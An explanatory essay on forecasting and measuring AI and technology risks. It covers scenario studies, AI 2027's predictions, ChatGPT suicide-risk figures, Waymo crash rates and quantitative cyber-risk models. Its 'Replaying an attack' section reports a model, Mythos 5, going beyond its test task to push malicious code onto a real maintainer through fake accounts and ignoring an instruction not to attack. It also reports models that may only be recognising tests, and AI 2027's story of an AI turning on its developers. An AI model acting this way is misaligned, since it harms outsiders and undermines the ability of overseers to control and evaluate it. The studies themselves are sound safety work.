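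Early experiments found that scenarios can widen the ranges people forecast and can also make people more confident in their forecasts. Paul Schoemaker argued in 1993 that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow for uncertain quantities, but they also judge detailed stories to be more likely than the conjunction rule allows, so a convincing story about an extreme outcome can lead them to widen their range. Business students in his experiments gave wider ranges after working with several scenarios. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) found that people who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts, even when the scenarios contradicted each other. These results are compatible, since someone can give a wider range and feel surer that it is right.

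Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that management students who went through a scenario exercise were less susceptible to framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains rather than losses. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied practitioners who judged long-term investments in their own field. Considering several scenarios did not make these experts more or less confident overall. They favored an investment more if it proved useful in a scenario and less if it did not, and they came to prefer flexible options.

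Preferring flexibility is sensible after seeing how much the future could vary. The other shift is harder to assess. An expert who had never considered a future has good reason to change her mind about an investment that would fail in it. If she had already allowed for that future, reading about it gives her no new reason, and if she changes her mind anyway, whoever chose the scenarios has influenced her decision. To find out whether such changes are improvements, researchers need forecasts they can compare with events.

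### Experts imagine the end of Canada

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected experts' predictions over almost 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes the usual task, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, but their predictions were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance.

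Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many small ideas and distrust grand ones. The foxes' forecasts were better calibrated, and they were better at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low probabilities to events that did not.

Tetlock then asked experts to work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, they started from the general possibility that the country might break up and explored increasingly specific versions of it. For example, Quebec secedes and the rest of the country fragments, with the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario while Alberta seeks closer ties with the United States.

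Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, according to Econlib, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%. The experts had raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. Foxes who specialised in the country in question made the largest errors. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

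The Tel Aviv physicians whose estimates for one patient summed to 164% made almost the same mistake. Support theory explains both cases by proposing that describing a possibility in detail brings more reasons for it to mind. One likely reason that foxes, the better forecasters, did worse at this is that they change their minds more readily. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. This readiness helps when they are responding to real events, but in a scenario exercise the events are imagined, and a specialist knows enough about Canada to make almost any version of its collapse sound plausible.

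### A tournament with a control group

A later experiment, which Tetlock helped run, seems to show the opposite. From 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a tournament in which five university teams forecast world events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* how their team randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. The researchers also varied whether people worked alone, alone but with other people's forecasts visible, or in teams. The resulting nine groups averaged 177 members.

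The first year's scores covered 85 questions. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, and the researchers scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gave Berlusconi a 90% chance of leaving, and so a 10% chance of staying, would have scored

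(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

because he resigned that November. If he had stayed, the same forecast would have scored (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Zero is the best possible score and 2 the worst, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score (lower is better) by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely expects an average score of 0.18 if she says 90%, and 0.20 if she says either 80% or 100%.

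Both kinds of training helped. Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none (p < 0.001), and forecasters with probability training were more accurate still (p = 0.026 for the difference between the two). Mellers and colleagues also give average scores for different stages of a question's life, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Averaging their figures across the solo, crowd-informed and team forecasters gives:

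| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Probability training reduced error by 11% to 14% at every stage, while scenario training reduced it by about 9% in the first week and hardly at all later. Perhaps imagining several futures is most useful before the news has ruled any of them out. The differences are small, though, and the researchers did not test this pattern directly.

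The scenario training included more than storytelling. People in that group learned to think of new futures and take more possibilities seriously, but also to draw decision trees, avoid overpredicting change, and make sure that the probabilities of competing outcomes added up to no more than 100%. The last two instructions address most of what went wrong in the Canadian exercise. People in the probability group learned to look for reference classes (groups of similar past events that supply a base rate), average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence.

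Testing the effect of stories alone would require another group that learned the rules about coherence without imagining any futures. If that group did as well as the scenario group, the stories would have added nothing. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training after the first year, so the second year's results do not help answer this question. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a training module that still had forecasters imagine possible futures, but also had them consider several reference classes before turning to the details of the event.

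Forecasts that start from a base rate can still score badly on a single question. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the months passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 15%, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, equivalent to about 19%. This does not show that the trained teams reasoned badly, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

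### How the same exercise can help or hurt

Suppose an analyst gives a country a 70% chance of staying united and a 10% chance for each of three ways it could break up. After a scenario exercise, she still gives unity 70% but raises the break-ups to 30%, 30% and 28%, for a total of 158%. If the country stays united, her Brier score across the four outcomes gets worse, from 0.12 to 0.35. If it breaks up, her score improves, from 1.32 to between 1.15 and 1.19. If the three break-ups are equally likely, the exercise improves her score on average only when the country has more than about a 59% chance of breaking up.

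The scenario exercise made the forecasts of Tetlock's experts less accurate because Canada stayed united. If Quebec had seceded, the same exercise might have made the experts seem farsighted. But most upheavals that people can imagine do not happen in any given period, so an exercise that makes all of them seem more likely will usually reduce accuracy.

If the analyst divides all her estimates by 1.58, they add up correctly, but unity falls to 44% and her score if the country stays united gets even worse, at 0.41. She needs to subtract the excess from the break-up estimates instead, which she can't work out from arithmetic alone. A warning against overpredicting change, like the one in the tournament's scenario training, would help her see this.

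The tournament also made the error Tetlock found harder to commit. Most of its questions had two outcomes and asked only for the chance that the event would occur, so the two probabilities always summed to 100%. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, which leaves less room for elaborate sequences of events than the future of a country does. The tournament also compared scenario trainees with people who had no training, whereas Tetlock compared experts' estimates before and after the exercise. Imagining futures could therefore have inflated the experts' estimates in Tetlock's study and, along with instruction in probability, improved forecasts in the tournament.

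Written scenarios about AI are more like the Canadian exercise. They cover years and describe upheavals, and their readers usually get no help turning the story into a probability.

### AI 2027 and its probability

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the story, AI systems take over coding at the fictional company OpenBrain in early 2027. About a year later they reach superintelligence, meaning they far outperform the best humans at every mental task. China steals the company's leading model. Staff then find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races ahead and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030, while in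 the other the company slows down and humans keep control.

*AI 2027* was published without a probability for the whole story, but its authors did estimate how likely parts of it were. Their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, was 2027. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can come well before the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

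In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. If those goals were independent of the timing, the chance of both would be 2% to 4%, before accounting for the theft, the committee or any other detail.

Many readers took the story as a firm prediction anyway. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles that implied the authors had been confident of 2027. Some also compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030, a move of about two and a half years rather than nearly four. The authors had added a note about modes and medians to the scenario's introduction in November 2025, seven months after publication.

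### Eight lottery tickets

One objection is that a scenario with so many parts is very unlikely to come true. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the scenario's appeal to that of the Linda problem and multiplied the probabilities of its parts. If the scenario requires eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, its probability is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

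That figure depends almost entirely on the probabilities assigned to the steps. If each of the eight steps is 50% likely given the ones before, the answer is 0.4%, and if each is 80% likely, it is 17%. Independence is an especially poor assumption here, because if an AI can do most of a software engineer's work, an AI that can do most of a researcher's work becomes more likely. If one of Marcus's eight tickets wins, the product rises twentyfold but is still less than one in a billion, because under independence one success doesn't change the odds of the other seven. A sensible observer who saw the first surprising step of a story come true would also raise their estimates for the remaining steps.

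Marcus also made a better argument, that a delay in any step delays every step after it. A story that uses the most likely duration for each step can therefore end on an unlikely date. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. A writer who always picks the most likely duration will get a total of 24 months. That is the shortest possible total and has only a 13% chance, while the average is about 43 months.

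Lifland himself raised another problem with picking the most likely event each time. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who goes month by month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one in two years is 52%. He thought the team should perhaps have included more strange events, but each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

The team's reply to the compounding objection is that the story represents a class of futures. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to make the main points the most likely ones and then had to fill in the rest. This is a good answer to anyone who multiplies the probabilities of every detail, because any future will contain countless details that nobody would have thought likely. For example, a 17-step account of last week would have looked almost impossible a month ago.

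A scenario can stand for a class of futures only if its authors say in advance which futures belong to the class. Anyone can check whether "AI systems automate AI research before 2028" came true, but "something roughly like AI 2027" lets an author count near misses afterwards. Readers also see one or two futures in detail and nothing of the others, and the same arrangement led mechanics to underestimate the probability of branches missing from a fault tree. AI 2027's second ending does not solve this problem, because both endings begin from nearly the same premises and have superhuman AI arriving at about the same time.

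Lifland said that writing the second ending was useful because the team kept failing to produce a realistic story in which governments slowed AI down long enough to make it safe by a comfortable margin. This difficulty may mean that such an outcome is unlikely or only that it is hard to imagine, and Tetlock's research on experts is a reason not to equate the two.

### How the dated predictions fared

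*AI 2027* gives dates and figures, so people can score its predictions, which they cannot do with most warnings about AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

The average combines some very different results. The scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative descriptions, such as coding agents that work like junior employees, were on schedule.

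The 65% figure comes from averaging within categories first. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the full version of the same assessment, explains that seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power, which the authors consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. That is a reasonable argument for the lower figure, and the authors deserve credit for choosing it even though it is less flattering.

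In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Marcus had thought it unlikely that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025 and had expected a delay there to push back the rest of the scenario, but by late 2026 there was no delay on this measure.

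The team's quantitative model had been less accurate than its scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Everyone on the team now expects AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

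This is a success for the scenario, but one accurate figure cannot confirm the whole narrative, particularly when other figures from it were running late four months earlier. Tadepalli (2026) makes this point step by step in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt a separate step, that superhuman AI researchers would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field. They think this step will depend on things like collecting data outside AI research, which faster coding does not provide. Suppose METR's report raises someone's probability for the research step from 40% to 80%, and she gives the next step a 50% chance if the research step happens. Her probability for both should rise from 20% to 40%. Readers who feel that the whole story is coming true may also raise their probability for the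 next step, without any evidence about it.

The advice to start from base rates has also run into difficulties with AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (the name Mellers and colleagues gave to the top 2% of participants in their tournament) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Past events are a good guide when the future resembles them, but when a technology is speeding up, a forecaster has to decide whether to use the level of past progress or its growth as the reference class, and the two can give very different forecasts.

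More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves. This success warrants some caution, because readers mostly hear about old forecasts that turned out well. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the scenario's technical predictions held up but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Astral Codex Ten notes, for instance, that the wave of AI propaganda it predicted never materialised. Much of what *AI 2027* describes for the years after 2026 is political: a theft by a foreign government, a vote on whether to slow down, and a deal between the United States and China.

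## Named victims and published rates in deployed AI systems

AI systems already in use leave records, so an assessor can compare a real case with a measured rate. Either the case or the rate can come first. OpenAI published figures on suicidal users two months after a family sued it over their son's death. The driverless taxi company Waymo was already publishing crash rates when one of its cars killed a well-known cat.

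### One death and 0.15% of users

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, and that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

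Both counts could be accurate. If so, the software detected the danger and ChatGPT repeatedly recommended help, but the conversations continued. A developer could easily miss that failure by testing single messages and counting how often the chatbot suggested a helpline. By October 2025, OpenAI had built a test from long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on it.

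The best-known rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI described conversations that raise such concerns as "extremely rare". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. Both descriptions are correct, but a manager staffing a crisis team needs the count. If each reviewer could read 50 of these conversations a day, five days a week, reading one per user would take about 4,800 reviewers.

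The 1.2 million also depends on how well OpenAI's software recognises these conversations. OpenAI says it has to balance precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, against recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the software flags. It gives neither figure for the 0.15%. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, false alarms would make up about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the people at risk, the true number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a later rise or fall might not reflect a change in users.

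The estimate covers a single week. The total for a year could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people were in distress every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

Even a perfect count of worrying conversations would not show how many harms ChatGPT caused or prevented. Someone who writes to a chatbot about suicide may have felt suicidal long before the conversation, which may have helped or made things worse. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's weekly users died at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year, and OpenAI's count could be the same either way. Lawsuits can't fill this gap because lawyers hear from bereaved families but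 not from people whom a conversation helped to stay alive.

In its one published comparison over time, OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, but it did not publish the starting rate. If one in 50 of the 1.2 million users had been getting a poor reply each week, a 65% cut would spare 15,600 people. If the rate had been one in 1,000, the same cut would spare 780. OpenAI's laboratory tests, in which 9% of the new model's replies still fell short, can't supply the missing rate because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty. Experts can also disagree about what counts as a poor reply. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

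The lawsuit seems to have influenced OpenAI's decisions sooner than the published rate did. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The plan included stronger protections for teenagers, a way to add trusted contacts, and sending some conversations that show acute distress to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure eight weeks later. Some of the planned work may have begun before the suit, so the timing at most suggests that the suit prompted it.

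More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit a mother filed in June 2026, and Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight complaints are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

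Late in 2026, it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible for the deaths over which families were suing it, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. A verdict for the Raines would establish, by a legal standard, that ChatGPT contributed to one death, but it would not show how often ChatGPT contributes to deaths.

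### A cat and 271 million miles

In October 2025 a Waymo taxi ran over KitKat, a cat who lived at a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away. The story spread around the world, and a city supervisor called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars.

The death of KitKat, a cat hit by a Waymo car, pointed to a specific hazard. An engineer could reasonably ask what the car would have detected if a toddler had crawled there instead. No one could have arrived at that question from Waymo's headline crash rates, which count only crashes that injure people or set off airbags. There is also no good rate for human drivers to compare with, since they seldom file a police report when they hit a cat.

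The evidence on injuries to people is much better. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

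Waymo's estimated 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. A 95% Poisson interval around 3 events runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It does not compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. The benefit of taking a Waymo instead of a lift from a careful friend is probably smaller than the table suggests.

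Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

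Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. Still, it must by law report its crashes to the regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its researchers have also put their methods through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million miles.

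Waymo's figures for individual cities include three reductions of exactly 100% in serious crashes, and they deserve very different amounts of trust:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | Under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

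Ordinary human drivers would have had a fair chance of matching Waymo's Atlanta record. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Waymo's rate there is about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Most readers of "100% fewer" will not see how many crashes were expected. An earlier update, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), listed 1.2 expected crashes beside Atlanta's zero, so a careful reader could see how little the zero proved.

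Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash, which the overall average does not show. It had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The figures do not account for fault, so they do not show how often another driver hit the Waymo.

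Critics can also err by comparing Waymo with the wrong human rate. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make Waymo look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

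Waymo has tried to give its rates some of the emotional force of an individual case. "These percentages describe a rate, but what they add up to is people," it wrote in the update that CleanTechnica quoted. It estimated that its cars, driving more than 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Nobody can identify the people who were spared, so reports can name only those a Waymo did hit. Waymo's own rate implies nearly three injury crashes a week, and there will be more to report as the fleet grows, even if the cars get safer.

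KitKat's death influenced at least one politician. The published rates have a limited role inside Waymo. Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to decide whether new software is safe enough, and then uses the crash record to check that its process works.

### Replaying an attack

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was supposed to be solving a security puzzle on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the model had instead submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards,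 so the conditions were unlike ordinary use.

AISI had run the puzzle 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, or 8%. That average is not representative of any one model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

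Nine events occurred in 43 runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the nine events might not have happened without an earlier one. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval for the event rate would be roughly 10% to 36%.

At that stage AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was in other settings. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find out by replaying the incident. When a model works on a long task, software periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary so the model can continue. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model carry on. A simulator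 supplied the responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

Researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers asked it directly about the situation, it needed about four of these pieces to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

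The original incident could have happened because Mythos 5 lacked the information it needed, but the replay makes that explanation much less plausible. A person's death cannot be replayed in this way, which is one reason it is so much harder to determine whether ChatGPT caused one.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the behaviour occurred elsewhere. Anyone who asks how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders can now choose from four answers:

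| Setting | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | Runs with any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Replay with up to 16 added facts | Attack continues | Every sample |
| Replay with an instruction not to attack | Attack continues | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| 100 simulated challenges | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |

The rate in the replay is high partly because each trial began when the model was already about to attack. The simulated challenges opened with a record of failed attempts at the task, which may make a model more likely to take extreme measures. None of the four rates measures the chance that Mythos 5 would attack somebody during ordinary work, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply outside security challenges.

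They gave the same challenges to seven other models:

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
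| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The average across the eight models is about 14%, which is a poor guide to any of them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their results are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way, so it might have gone further in an easier environment. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate might have been lower if it had believed that it could hurt someone.

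Without waiting for any of these rates, AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and soon afterwards began to tighten its controls on internet access and introduce live monitoring. One case justified these steps because they were a small burden compared with a successful attack on widely used software. The replay is more useful for deciding which precautions to trust. It suggests that telling a model more about its potential victims may achieve little, and that a direct prohibition helps a great deal but is not reliable enough to replace a technical barrier.

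### Where incident counts come from

The number of known incidents depends heavily on where people look. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and that a check of those in August found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

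Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although Claude's behaviour had not changed, because the wider search included many more transcripts from other kinds of work. For most purposes 141,000 is the better denominator, since it covers tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet. But all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet while it was told it was in a simulation. The rate therefore depends on how often people make that error and on how Claude behaves when they do.

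The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, two public databases of AI incidents, rely mainly on news reports, so their yearly totals can rise just because more reporters look for victims. Charts based on news coverage can also place incidents in the wrong period. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January but became public in September, so such a chart would show it as part of an autumn increase.

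News coverage also affects which harms enter these databases. A database built from news reports would probably include KitKat but omit most of the roughly 180 injury crashes behind Waymo's rate. The regulator's records should contain those crashes, and dividing their number by Waymo's published mileage gives a rate.

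## Risk models that put numbers on scenarios

Waymo can calculate a crash rate from its crashes and miles driven. There is no such record for a harm that has not happened yet, but an assessor can describe how it would come about, break the description into steps and estimate a number for each step. Nuclear engineers have used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, since the 1970s. Two proposals from December 2025 adapt it to AI. In one, SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, puts numbers on mostly familiar kinds of cyberattack. In the other, one group of people would imagine catastrophes that have never occurred, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and costly they would be.

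### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues set out SaferAI's method in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to cyberattacks.

The modellers first generate candidate scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. One set of lists gives 560 combinations. They mostly keep realistic scenarios that are common in past records and that AI might plausibly change, and for cyberattacks they kept nine.

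They then describe each scenario with four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Multiplying the four gives the expected loss per year. The chance of success is usually the most complicated, so they split it into the steps an attacker has to complete, making each step small enough that an expert could reasonably estimate it.

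The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk if attackers got no useful help from AI. The modellers estimate it from past statistics and case histories, and a specialist reviews the result. To test this review, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch large errors, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who sees a finished figure may still be drawn towards it.

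The fourth step is to pick indicators of what an AI system can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, so for its phishing estimates SaferAI assumed that technical skill is a rough guide to it. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and soon out of date.

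Experts then estimate the uplift. For example, they are told the hardest task an AI can reliably solve and estimate how likely an attacker with that AI is to complete a given step. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their answers and revise them. A scenario with ten quantities and five levels of AI ability requires 50 such answers from each expert.

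Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a random value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

### An invented fraud

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt a certain type of fraud five times a year. Of these attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $2 million a year. With AI, experts expect 30 groups to make ten attempts each a year, with a 3% success rate and a loss of $1.2 million per success. The expected loss is then $10.8 million a year, 5.4 times as much.

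| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise | Yearly loss if only this quantity had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 24% | $7.2 million |
| Attempts per group | 5 | 10 | 2 | 41% | $5.4 million |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 24% | $7.2 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 11% | $9.0 million |

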